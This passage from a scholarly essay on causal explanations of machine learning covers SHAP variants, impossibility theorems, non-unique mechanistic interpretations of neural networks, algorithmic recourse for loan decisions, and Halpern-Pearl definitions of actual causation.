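| Causal | How does the expected output change when someone brings about these values in the world? |
| Asymmetric | How does the expected output change when someone learns the causes before their effects? |
| cc-Shapley | How does the expected outcome change when someone learns this value, with others set from outside? |

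Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing therefore resolves much of the dispute. Janzing and colleagues are right about the program, and a conditional value of 0.25 for an unused input is also correct as a measure of what that input reveals about the output.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, reach a similar view by asking what it means for an input to have no importance. Suppose that in the two-input example the real outcome always equals the inputs. Then x2 is irrelevant by one definition, because f ignores it, but relevant by another, because it is associated with the outcome. By a third definition, an input is irrelevant if it adds no information once the other inputs are known. By a fourth, it is irrelevant if the best predictor without it is just as accurate. By the last two definitions x1 is irrelevant as well, because x2 could replace it, even though f uses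 only x1. Raskutti and colleagues don't look for a universally correct definition, but they advise against benchmarking methods against one another unless the methods target the same definition.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Someone who has chosen a version of SHAP may still want to use its importances for something else, for example to predict what a change to the input would do. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that the importances may be no better than random guessing as a guide to the predictor's behaviour. The result applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linearity means that the explanation of a sum of predictors is the sum of their explanations. The proof also assumes that the predictor could be any member of a moderately rich class, which neural networks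 easily satisfy.

A predictor with one input shows why. Suppose that a third of applicants earn 40, a third 50 and a third 60, and that predictor A's score equals income. Predictor B gives the same scores at those three incomes, but its score peaks at 62 for an income of 58, then falls to 58 for an income of 62. An applicant who earns 60 scores 60 with either predictor, and the average score is 50, so completeness requires her income to have an importance of +10 in both cases. Yet earning 2 more would raise her score with A and lower it with B, so someone who sees only the +10 can't tell whether the extra income would help or hurt her score.

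Linearity extends the problem to predictors with many inputs. If the score is a sum of separate terms, one for each input, SHAP and Integrated Gradients explain each term on its own, so each importance can mislead in the same way. The assumption about rich classes matters because a linear predictor can't bend like B. If the applicant knew the predictor was linear, she could infer from an importance of +10 for an income 10 above the average that each extra unit of income adds one point to the score.

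The theorem shows that we can't, in general, infer how a predictor responds to changes from importances of this kind, though a particular predictor may be smooth enough for the inference to work. This doesn't make the importances incorrect. The +10 is still a correct statement about the difference between her score and the average. SHAP has both completeness and linearity, so *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) misreports the theorem when it says that the two "cannot coexist".

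The applicant can avoid the difficulty by asking a narrower question, such as whether an income of 62 would raise her score, and running the predictor at 62 to find out. The gradient, although it isn't complete, shows whether a very small change in income would raise or lower the score. For behaviour over a wider range, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the predictor repeatedly, which can do better than more elaborate attribution methods once someone has defined the task. This supports Karimi's view in one respect, because asking what happens when an input is set to 62 is an interventional query with a definite answer. But that answer is a score, which the predictor gives without anyone having to assign importances to the inputs.

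Caraker and colleagues proved a different impossibility theorem and checked the proof by computer. When engineers retrain a predictor on strongly correlated inputs, they may get f one time and g the next, so a ranking that reflects each predictor has to change. No ranking can therefore be faithful to each predictor, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of inputs. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent had unstable importances. They propose averaging SHAP values over many retrained predictors and reporting ties between interchangeable inputs.

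So the main reason a bank gives for refusing an applicant could depend on the random seed used in training. That may well be unfair, but it doesn't show that the explanation of either predictor is wrong. The average describes the predictors that the training procedure tends to produce, but the bank used only one of those predictors to refuse the applicant.

### Baselines and shares of credit

Suppose everyone agrees to ask about a single predictor and to set its inputs directly. Each v(S) in the marginal version is then the average result of intervening on the predictor's inputs, so by Karimi's standard it has a correct value, and the bank can compute it. Two choices remain that the predictor doesn't determine.

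An input's importance depends on the baseline it is compared with. Janzing and colleagues discuss a predictor that adds two independent inputs, each of which is 1 or 2. If the first input is 2 in 90 per cent of the data and the second in 10 per cent, their averages are 1.9 and 1.1. When both inputs are 2, their importances are their differences from these averages, 0.1 and 0.9, although the predictor treats them identically. Janzing and colleagues reasonably defend this result by arguing that the second input is further from its average and so does more to explain an unusual output. But a different population would give different importances for the same program and the same case.

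The other choice is how to divide the credit when inputs work together. Heskes and colleagues point out that the contributions in any single order of joining add up to the total, so any weighted average over the orders satisfies completeness. Shapley's equal weights come from requiring that players be treated symmetrically. Integrated Gradients also satisfies completeness and linearity, gives no credit to unused inputs and has its own symmetry property, yet it can divide the credit differently from Shapley's method.

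For f = x1 × x2², with a baseline of (0, 0) and the case (1, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1, but changing either input alone leaves it at 0. Shapley values switch each input from 0 to 1 in a single step. Whichever input is switched second gets all the credit, so averaging over the two orders gives each ½. Integrated Gradients raises both inputs together in tiny steps. When both equal a, the output is rising at a rate of a² through x1 and 2a² through x2. Adding up these rates from a = 0 to a = 1 gives ⅓ for x1 and ⅔ for x2.

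*Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that asking which of two such explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That goes too far when the methods answer different questions about the predictor, because a user's question can then show which method she needs. But the conclusion seems right here, where one method gives ½ and ½ and the other gives ⅓ and ⅔. Both use the same function and baseline, and running the predictor at every point between the baseline and the input would not favour either.

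## Does full access to a neural network single out one account of its mechanism?

Feature attribution treats the predictor as a single step from inputs to output, but Karimi also asks how the predictor's internal mechanisms work. When researchers exhaustively searched very small neural networks, they found many incompatible explanations of the same network, all of which passed the field's usual tests. They found this even though a causal model should be most useful for questions about internal mechanisms, because an engineer can read and overwrite any number inside a neural network.

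### A complete causal model with too many variables

The variables in the network's own SCM are its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the distribution of inputs, P(U), to represent the behaviour that someone wants to explain. To explain how a language model adds numbers, for example, a researcher would choose a P(U) made up of addition problems.

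Karimi cites mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks, as a case of "successful, exact causal discovery" on the computation graph. This overstates the achievement, because engineers specified the graph and training stored the weights, so there was nothing left to discover at that level. Karimi accepts that the difficulty is that nobody can follow billions of variables, and wants researchers to group them into a few that people can understand. But the detailed SCM may not determine a single way to group them.

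### Swapping values between inputs

A simple causal model is a causal abstraction of a detailed one when the two match under corresponding interventions. Here is an example adapted from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025). A network receives two pairs of inputs, each input 0 or 1, and has to report whether both pairs contain equal values or neither does. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero.

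- H1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and H2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- H3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) and H4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)
- K1 = ReLU(H1 + H2 − H3 − H4) and K2 = ReLU(H3 + H4 − H1 − H2)
- Y = K1 + K2, where 0 means "alike" and 1 means "not alike"

A natural hypothesis is that the network first computes whether x1 = x2 (B1) and whether x3 = x4 (B2), and then whether B1 and B2 have the same truth value. To test this, we have to say where B1 and B2 are in the network. We take B1 to be true when H1 = H2, and B2 to be true when H3 = H4.

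An interchange intervention takes the value a variable has on one input and inserts it while the network processes another. On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), H1 is 1 and H2 is 0. If we run the network on (0, 0, 0, 0) but overwrite H1 and H2 with these values, K1 becomes 1 and the output changes to "not alike". The algorithm gives the same output, because B1 is now false while B2 is still true.

A wrong hypothesis can fail this test. Suppose someone thinks H1 and H2 hold a copy of x1. Then inserting their values from (1, 1, 0, 0) into a run on (0, 0, 0, 0) should have the same effect as changing x1 to 1, which would break the match between x1 and x2. But H1 and H2 are 0 on both inputs, so the swap changes nothing and the output remains "alike".

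Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the general theory, uses it to measure how closely an algorithm approximates a network. For large language models, an approximate match is usually the realistic aim, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024).

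### Two copies of the same signal

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a general way to ask whether tests like this one single out an explanation. It treats an explanation as a simple stand-in for the network and defines an interpretability task by three choices:

- μ, a probability distribution over the causal queries that the explanation should answer;
- E, the class of admissible explanations, such as all circuits in the network;
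- D, a measure of how wrong an answer is.

The expected error of an explanation e is

L_μ(e) = E_{q∼μ}[ D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q) ].

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest expected error, apart from differences the researchers have agreed to ignore. Many existing scores fit this scheme. For example, interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L_μ when μ gives every swap the same probability and D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch.

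In the paper's example, a tiny network takes an input X, which is 0 or 1. A and B both copy X, and Y = A OR B. The admissible explanations are the four circuits that can be formed from A and B. Running a circuit means holding everything outside it at 0.

| | Y if X = 0 | Y if X = 1 | Y if X = 0 and someone sets A to 1 | Y if X = 0 and someone sets B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
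| Circuit {A} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit {B} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If μ covers only ordinary runs, as in the first two columns of results, {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all perfect, so the task isn't identifiable. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle the choice between {A} and {B}, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged. It also rules out {A, B}, the only circuit that is right in every column. Once μ includes interventions on A and B, {A, B} is the unique best explanation. In general, when some explanation answers every query perfectly, adding queries can only shrink the set of perfect explanations.

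Philosophers call a case like this overdetermination, because each of two causes would be enough on its own. It seems to be common in large networks. Researchers have found that removing an apparently important component may change little because other components compensate. They call this compensation the hydra effect.

However, the explanation that the richer task singles out, {A, B}, is the whole network, so it simplifies nothing. One could simplify it by merging A and B into a single variable Z, which is 1 if either of them is 1. The chain X → Z → Y correctly predicts the result of every intervention on the pair, but it doesn't show that there are two pathways. Both accounts are correct, and someone worried that A might fail needs the one with two pathways.

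### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how often explanations are unique by training networks small enough for them to list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when its two inputs differ.

The researchers explained the network in two ways. In the first, they looked for circuits by deleting everything outside each candidate and checking whether the candidate still computed XOR. They then tried to interpret every neuron in the successful circuits as a logic gate. In the second, they started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched its intermediate steps under interchange interventions.

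In the search for circuits, the researchers found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total. In the second approach, they tried only two of the 56 algorithms that, by their count, a network of this depth could use. They found 159 ways to match these two to the neurons with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

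A single neuron can often be interpreted as more than one logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is x1 + x2, which equals 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four possible binary inputs. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as true, and AND if we count only those above 1.5 as true. Either interpretation is acceptable if we can assign gates that fit it to the neurons in later layers.

As the researchers increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match to an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit counts are underestimates because the researchers skipped the largest circuits. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced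 the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement. The neuron that computes x1 + x2 counts how many inputs are 1, and the OR and AND interpretations each discard part of that count. They conflict only because the researchers limited variables to true or false. The totals also count two circuits as different if one just has an extra connection. The deletion test resembles the first two columns of the table for A and B, which also failed to distinguish the circuits there. But the matches to algorithms also passed interchange interventions, so weak tests explain only part of the problem.

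### Do larger networks have the same problem?

Méloux and colleagues concede that their networks are very unlike large language models. They did train a somewhat larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Each of these can be combined with the earlier layers to form a working circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least as many.

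*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that in large language models, circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. A large network contains so many possible circuits that different sets of connections will sometimes add up to almost the same result. If the network's top answer scores well above the others, the small difference does not change the answer.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits in real language models were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high, the reverse of what the argument above might suggest. The paper also reports that two standard ways of disabling neurons, setting them to zero and giving them values from other inputs, gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. As with the deletion scores discussed earlier, the result depends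 on what counts as removal.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that circuits with different structures may carry out the same computation. If so, analyses that find different circuits disagree only about which parts to list. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and obtained circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test case by case whether two circuits amount to one explanation, because a difference in their parts doesn't settle it.

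### Perfect matches with untrained networks

So far, each variable in an algorithm has corresponded to particular neurons. But networks often spread information over many neurons. Researchers therefore recode the activations with a reversible function, called an alignment map, and swap the recoded values instead. For example, the earlier lamp can be recoded by describing it in terms of its total brightness and colour balance. A program searches for the alignment map that gives the highest interchange intervention accuracy.

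*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The proof's assumptions are fairly mild. The most important are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that in every layer some activations lead to each possible output. A complicated enough map can then recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and produce activations that lead to the required output.

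Their experiments show that this problem occurs in practice. They trained a network on a version of the pair-matching task above in which each input was a list of four numbers. When they allowed only linear maps, the accuracy of the algorithm that compares both pairs dropped substantially in the third layer. With more flexible maps, the drop disappeared. The most flexible maps reached over 80 per cent accuracy even on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. But an algorithm that begins by copying the first input remained at around 50 per cent, probably because the maps were still not flexible enough.

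The researchers also studied language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences like "Ann and Bob found a key. Bob gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Flexible maps matched the models to this algorithm with near-perfect accuracy, even when the weights were random. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training.

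In these cases, the map must have been performing the computation that the researchers would have attributed to the network. One sign of this is that accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data. The accuracy of linear maps also followed the model's own ability more closely. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear maps, but that they can't give a formal reason for the preference. Their theorem leaves open whether a trained network uses a given algorithm, but it shows that high accuracy is poor evidence that it does unless one restricts the map.

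### Testing explanations against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the many spots they tested. The paper proposes a check against similar false findings from methods for explaining networks. Researchers would apply a method to the trained network and to many copies with random weights, then count how often a random copy does at least as well as the trained network.

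The paper tries this on probes. A probe is a simple predictor trained to read a property, such as whether a film review is positive, from a network's activations. Researchers often take a successful probe as a sign that the network represents the property. In each of three tests, the paper used 100 randomised networks for comparison.

| Property | Network and data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative review | BERT, 1,000 sentences | every layer beat guessing, but none was significantly better than the random networks |
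| Part of speech | BERT, 500 sentences | only the middle layers were significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160m, place names | the last layers were clearly better |

A random network can do well because the words themselves carry much of the information. A review that contains "dreadful" is probably negative, and random layers can preserve some information about that word. In the test on places, the researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained word representations as input. These representations alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and the output of the random layers still explained about 38 per cent.

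The results don't show that BERT ignores sentiment. A probe can show that information is present, but not whether the network computed or used it, and a simple property of the words is a weak test of either. The comparison is still useful because it measures what training added, but it can't make an explanation unique, since several incompatible explanations of a trained network may all beat explanations of random networks.

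### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Joshi and colleagues argue that anyone who makes a claim about a network's internals should state the estimand, the kinds of intervention involved and the equivalence class that the evidence leaves open. In the earlier example with A and B, a researcher who finds that setting A to 1 makes Y equal 1 can claim that A is sufficient for that result, but not that A is the mechanism behind Y. The experiment doesn't show that A is necessary or that no other component would do as well. In fact, removing A has no effect on an ordinary run, because B still copies X.

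Joshi and colleagues classify the claim that a component is necessary as a counterfactual claim about a particular input, and think such claims are mostly hard to verify. This seems too pessimistic for a neural network, because one can run the same input again without the component, although ruling out every alternative pathway is much harder.

A pilot study examined 186 claims from 50 papers to estimate how often papers claim more than their methods can support. For each claim, an annotator recorded the level of Pearl's ladder of causation that the method could reach and the level that the wording implied. For example, a probe provides evidence of association, but saying that a network "encodes" something was scored as a counterfactual claim. The wording went beyond the method in 99 of the 185 claims that could be scored, or 53.5 per cent. In 23 of those 99, the gap was two levels.

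The study has serious weaknesses. The main annotator was a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, working under human supervision, and people checked 43 of the claims against the original papers. When seven language models classified all the claims from the same instructions, the share they marked as going too far ranged from 34 to 66 per cent, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 42 per cent this time. Agreement about the level of the wording was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. They also give the number of annotated papers as 50 in most places but 57 in a description of their data files.

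The figure depends on how one reads ordinary scientific language. The study scored cautious statements such as "may encode" as if they were unqualified. It also treated "the circuit" as a claim that there is only one, though the phrase may just refer to the circuit that a paper has described. If one excuses claims whose gap rests only on such conventional wording, the figure falls to 47 per cent. The researchers' own usage also varies. Their checklist for other researchers lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association and interchange interventions as a source of counterfactual evidence, but the study's instructions put these interventions one level lower.

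Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the gap rate as evidence that the underlying findings are untrustworthy. The study is reasonable evidence that the field's vocabulary is ambiguous, but the exact percentage means little. Their main argument doesn't depend on that percentage, since the example of A and B shows why a claim about "the" mechanism needs more than one successful intervention.

### Is there one true algorithm?

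A realist would reply that the network implements a particular algorithm, and that researchers have not yet run enough tests to find it. Joshi and colleagues give an analogy that suits this view, although they use it to show that what one can learn depends on the tools available. A magnetised iron filing looks and weighs the same as an ordinary one, but the two respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, intervening on A and B ruled out two of the three circuits, and testing new names exposed alignment maps that fitted only the old names.

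*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't reject realism. It replies that a realist who wants to recover the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out, so the question of identifiability remains. This is fair, but it doesn't settle whether enough interventions would always provide that evidence.

An example from Geiger and colleagues suggests that they would not. It uses another circuit for the pair-matching task. One part, D1, records whether the first pair matches. Another part, D2, works out the final answer directly from all four inputs. The circuit outputs D2, so D1 has no effect on the output.

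Two new variables, B1 and B2, can describe the same circuit. B1 is D1, and B2 is true when D1 and D2 have the same value. B2 is then true exactly when the second pair matches, and the output is "alike" exactly when B1 and B2 are the same. In this description, the circuit checks each pair and then compares the results, like the algorithm at the start of this section. B1 affects the output, even though D1, which always has the same value, does not.

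Both descriptions correctly predict the result of any intervention, once it is translated into their variables. They differ in what counts as changing one variable. Changing B1 while keeping B2 fixed means changing both D1 and D2. No further experiment on the circuit can show which description is right unless someone first decides what counts as changing one variable.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that this can mislead researchers even when they allow only linear maps. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but has no outgoing connections. The model already has a separate direction in its activations that makes the next verb singular or plural. An alignment map can link the neuron to that direction, so that gender seems to control whether the verb is "is" or "are".

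For example, let g be the new neuron's value, −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. Let n be the value along the other direction, negative for "is" and positive for "are". In a sentence about one man, g = −1 and n = −1. Suppose the alignment map describes the activations by g and r, where r = n − g, so r = 0 here. If we insert g = +1 from a sentence about one woman and keep r at 0, n becomes r + g = 1, and the verb changes to "are". If we overwrite only the neuron, n stays at −1 and the verb remains "is".

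The researchers found features of this kind in real language models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, even with linear maps.

A realist can point out that neither the added neuron nor D1 has outgoing connections. These facts about the network's SCM favour descriptions in which changing one variable means changing one physical part. Requiring such descriptions rules out the gender feature and the recoded circuit. But it would also rule out any real variable that a network spreads over many neurons, and there is considerable evidence that networks do this.

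Philosophers have faced a similar problem with physical computers. If any mapping from physical states to computational ones is allowed, almost any object can count as running almost any program, so most philosophers concluded that the mapping has to meet stricter conditions. Geiger and colleagues think the best way to choose these conditions is by how well the resulting explanations generalise and predict. That is sensible, and the failure on new names shows that this approach can expose bad maps. But a test of generalisation could not separate {A} from {B}, which behave identically on every input, or the one-pathway account of that network from the two-pathway account.

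A network also doesn't have to contain a short algorithm. Even the best admissible explanation may give wrong answers to many queries, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting its remaining error. Networks that researchers build around a known circuit avoid this uncertainty, but most networks learn their solutions through training.

Karimi is therefore right that the network's SCM determines the answer to each fully specified question about its internals, such as what the output would be if A were 0 on this input. The SCM can also be used to refute many proposed explanations. But a short account of the mechanism has to leave things out, and the SCM doesn't settle which variables to keep or which interventions the account must get right. An engineer checking for backup pathways and a student learning how the network compares two pairs could reasonably make different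 choices.

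## Why was this decision made, and what would have changed it?

Most people who lose out under an automated decision, such as a refused loan, want to know why it was made and what would have changed it, rather than how the predictor's circuits work. Karimi treats both questions as counterfactual, but a causal model answers the second far more directly than the first.

### The nearest approval and the cheapest action

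A counterfactual explanation is the input most similar to the actual one among those that would change the predictor's output. If x is the applicant's form and f(x) is the decision on it, the explanation is the x′ that minimises dist(x, x′) among inputs with f(x′) ≠ f(x), where dist measures how far apart two forms are. Someone has to choose dist, and many methods also exclude implausible inputs.

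Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that a counterfactual explanation describes the situation an applicant needs to reach but not how she can reach it. They propose causal recourse, which is the easiest action that changes the output once the action's effects on the other inputs are included.

In one example, a bank grants a loan if salary + 5 × savings reaches 225,000. The applicant earns 75,000 and has savings of 25,000, which leaves her 25,000 short. If salary doesn't affect savings, she needs a salary of 100,000 or savings of 30,000. But people in the example save 30 per cent of their salary, so savings = 0.3 × salary + U, where U is the part of savings that doesn't depend on salary. Her U is 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. Each extra unit of salary therefore adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 to her total, and a rise of 10,000 closes the gap.

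| | Salary | Savings | Salary + 5 × savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 75,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 |
| Higher salary, same savings | 100,000 | 25,000 | 225,000 |
| Higher savings, same salary | 75,000 | 30,000 | 225,000 |
| Higher salary, savings follow | 85,000 | 28,000 | 225,000 |

The researchers measured the size of each change as a share of that input's range in the data. By this measure, the nearest counterfactual is the one with 5,000 more in savings, but it requires her to make a change about twice as large as the pay rise. The pay rise moves her further from where she started because both inputs change, but she has to make only one of the changes herself.

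Ignoring how inputs affect one another can also produce advice that fails. A model might predict better rice yields on higher ground if temperature stays the same, but a farmer who moves uphill also gets lower temperatures, so the predicted yield may not improve. Karimi and colleagues proved that advice taken straight from a counterfactual explanation generally has the intended result only if the inputs it changes don't affect other inputs.

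They also tried their method on German credit records. For a 32-year-old man whom the predictor classed as risky, the nearest counterfactual was being 38 years old. The causal method advised him to wait one year and borrow 800 less. Across 50 applicants, the advice from counterfactual explanations required on average 39 per cent more effort than the causal method's with one kind of predictor and 65 per cent more with another. The causal method selects the action that requires the least effort, so only the size of the gap is informative, and that depends on how effort is measured and on a causal graph that the researchers assumed.

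### What has to stay the same

Even the causal advice can mislead, as Beckers (2022) shows in *Causal Explanations and XAI* with a version of the same example. Suppose the applicant hears that a salary of 85,000 would be enough, finds a job that pays this, and spends the 3,000 that she would otherwise have added to her savings. Her total is then 85,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 210,000, and the bank refuses her again. Beckers therefore wants an explanation to state which variables nobody may tamper with. Leaving a variable alone is different from holding it at its current value, because her savings have to be free to rise with her salary.

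The answer also depends on whether an action adds to a variable's usual causes or replaces them. Suppose her salary rises to 80,000 and a relative gives her 2,500. If she goes on saving as before, her savings grow by 1,500 from her salary and 2,500 from the gift, and her total is exactly 225,000. If she treats the gift as a substitute for saving more, her savings reach only 27,500 and her total 217,500. Karimi and colleagues point out that nothing in an SCM determines which kind of action applies. Once someone specifies this, the SCM gives a single answer.

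Beckers proves that the various readings of a counterfactual explanation coincide if the inputs do not affect one another. This holds in the predictor's own causal model, where a clerk can type in each entry separately. An auditor who wants to know how the program would respond to a different form can therefore ignore the differences between these readings, but an applicant who has to change her actual circumstances can't, because changing one may change others.

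### Changing the decision or changing the outcome

The applicant could also borrow 5,000 from a relative and put it in her account. The bank would approve her loan, but she would be no better able to repay it. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, a favourable change in the predictor's output, from improvement, a favourable change in the real outcome. In its example, a hospital admits untested visitors if a predictor rates their risk of Covid as low. A visitor with a cough can get in by taking cough drops, which don't treat the infection.

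Causal recourse as Karimi and colleagues define it doesn't rule this out, because it accounts for how the inputs affect one another but not for how they relate to the real outcome. The advice may also involve suppressor variables, so Haufe and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to use it for anything except changing the model's output.

König and colleagues propose recommending the easiest action that makes a good real outcome sufficiently likely, so their method recommends acting only on causes of that outcome. They compared it with counterfactual explanations and ordinary causal recourse, using data from causal models they had specified themselves. In the three settings where gaming the predictor was possible and easy, the two older methods had improvement rates close to zero. In a test on hiring programmers, for instance, both recommended only polishing one's profile on GitHub,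 a site where programmers share code. The new method recommended a degree or work experience, which takes more effort but produces better programmers. All of these results assumed that the causal model was correct.

A person may want to contest a decision rather than improve. Suppose the organisers of an event turn someone away because a predictor associates her country of origin with Covid. She can't change where she comes from, and shouldn't have to. But if she learns that her predicted risk would have been lower with another country of origin, she can contest the decision. König and colleagues accept that an explanation used to contest a decision should be true to the predictor, while advice should be true to the world.

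### Advice that stops working

If many applicants follow the same advice, it can stop working. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema et al., 2025) gives the example of applicants who install tools that generate GitHub activity automatically. Activity then stops being a sign of skill, and once the company retrains its predictor on the new applicants, activity may no longer count.

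In a test based on college grade data, the researchers retrained the predictor after rejected applicants had followed the advice they were given. Acceptance rates fell by nearly 80 per cent for those who had followed counterfactual explanations or ordinary causal recourse, but did not change for those who had followed improvement-focused advice. The researchers had set up the test so that gaming the predictor was easier than improving, so it shows that such advice can fail badly but doesn't measure how often it does.

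Acting on a genuine cause is not always safe either. In one of their examples, 55 per cent of graduates are qualified for a job, so the predictor accepts graduates. It rejects people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity. These people all score low on autonomy, an unrecorded trait that also affects qualification. If they get degrees, only 18 per cent of them become qualified, but their records look the same as those of other graduates. Once they make up a fifth of the data, the retrained predictor rejects every graduate.

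*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) proposes designing the predictor and the advice together, so that people have less incentive to game the predictor and it stays accurate.

### What a bank can promise

All such advice requires a causal model of the applicant's circumstances, which a bank can seldom recover from its records with any certainty. Even a small error in the model can make the advice wrong. If the applicant's savings would rise by only 0.2 per unit of salary instead of 0.3, a salary of 85,000 would bring her total to 220,000, and she would change jobs but still be refused.

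A bank that knows the causal graph but not the equations can still give an applicant an estimate of how often an action would succeed among similar people, provided there are no hidden common causes. Similar people are those who match the applicant on everything the action does not affect. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup use this estimate, following *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020).

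The loan example shows how much weaker this promise is. In the simulation by Karimi and colleagues, U follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2,500. Someone who earns 85,000 needs savings of 28,000 to be approved, and so a U of at least 2,500, which only 16 per cent of people have. The applicant is one of them, but the bank can know this only by using the savings equation to infer U from her present savings. Without that step, she would have to earn about 98,200 before the bank could promise her a 95 per cent chance of approval, nearly as much as the 100,000 she would need if her savings did not rise at all.

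An estimate of improvement also gives a minimum rate of acceptance. Suppose a predictor's scores are accurate estimates of the chance of a good outcome, and it accepts anyone who scores above t. Let γ be the average score of those who follow the advice and η the share of them who are accepted. Those accepted score at most 1 and the others at most t, so γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t, which gives η ≥ (γ − t)/(1 − t). If the advice gives people a 95 per cent chance of a good outcome and t is 0.5, the predictor will accept at least 90 per cent of them. König and colleagues recommend expressing the promise as a probability for a stated group, such as people who share the applicant's postcode.

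### Two reasons, each of them enough

Why the bank refused someone is a harder question. Karimi writes that answering a "why" question involves finding the minimal changes to the input that would alter the output. He connects this with work by Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern on actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event rather than what tends to cause events of that kind.

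Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has a low income or high debt, and an applicant has both. Lawyers often ask whether an outcome would have occurred but for some fact. The bank would still have refused her if she had only one of the two. By this test neither her income nor her debt caused the refusal, so the test must be incomplete.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares three definitions that are meant to handle such cases. Under each of them, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if

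- the facts and the outcome both occurred;
- the outcome would not have occurred if the facts had been different while certain other variables were held at chosen values;
- no smaller part of the set meets these conditions.

The definitions differ in what values they allow the other variables to be held at. The original 2001 definition and its 2005 update allow values that the variables did not actually have, within limits. If the applicant's debt had been low, her income would have determined the decision, so her low income is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is her high debt. The modified 2015 definition allows only actual values. With her debt held at its actual high level, a better income would not have changed the decision. She would have got the loan only if both had been different, so her low income and high debt together are the cause, and each is part of it.

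Everyone in this dispute can use the same structural causal model and agree on every counterfactual. They can agree that the bank would still have refused the applicant if only her income had been higher or only her debt had been lower, and would have approved her if both had changed. They disagree only about which facts to call causes. Karimi's minimal changes correspond to the modified definition in this case, because the smallest change that gets her the loan is to both income and debt.

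Halpern thinks the modified definition may have an advantage because it distinguishes this bank from one that refuses only people with both problems. At that bank, each problem is a cause under all three definitions, because fixing either would have prevented the refusal. But he also writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and that the best he can hope to show is that a definition is useful.

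### The verdict depends on the variables

Suppose the bank's program checks income first, and checks debt only if the income is high enough. It still refuses the same people. But if the SCM includes a variable for whether the applicant failed the debt check, it shows that she never reached that check, so her low income is the only cause under all three definitions. A standard example has the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have.

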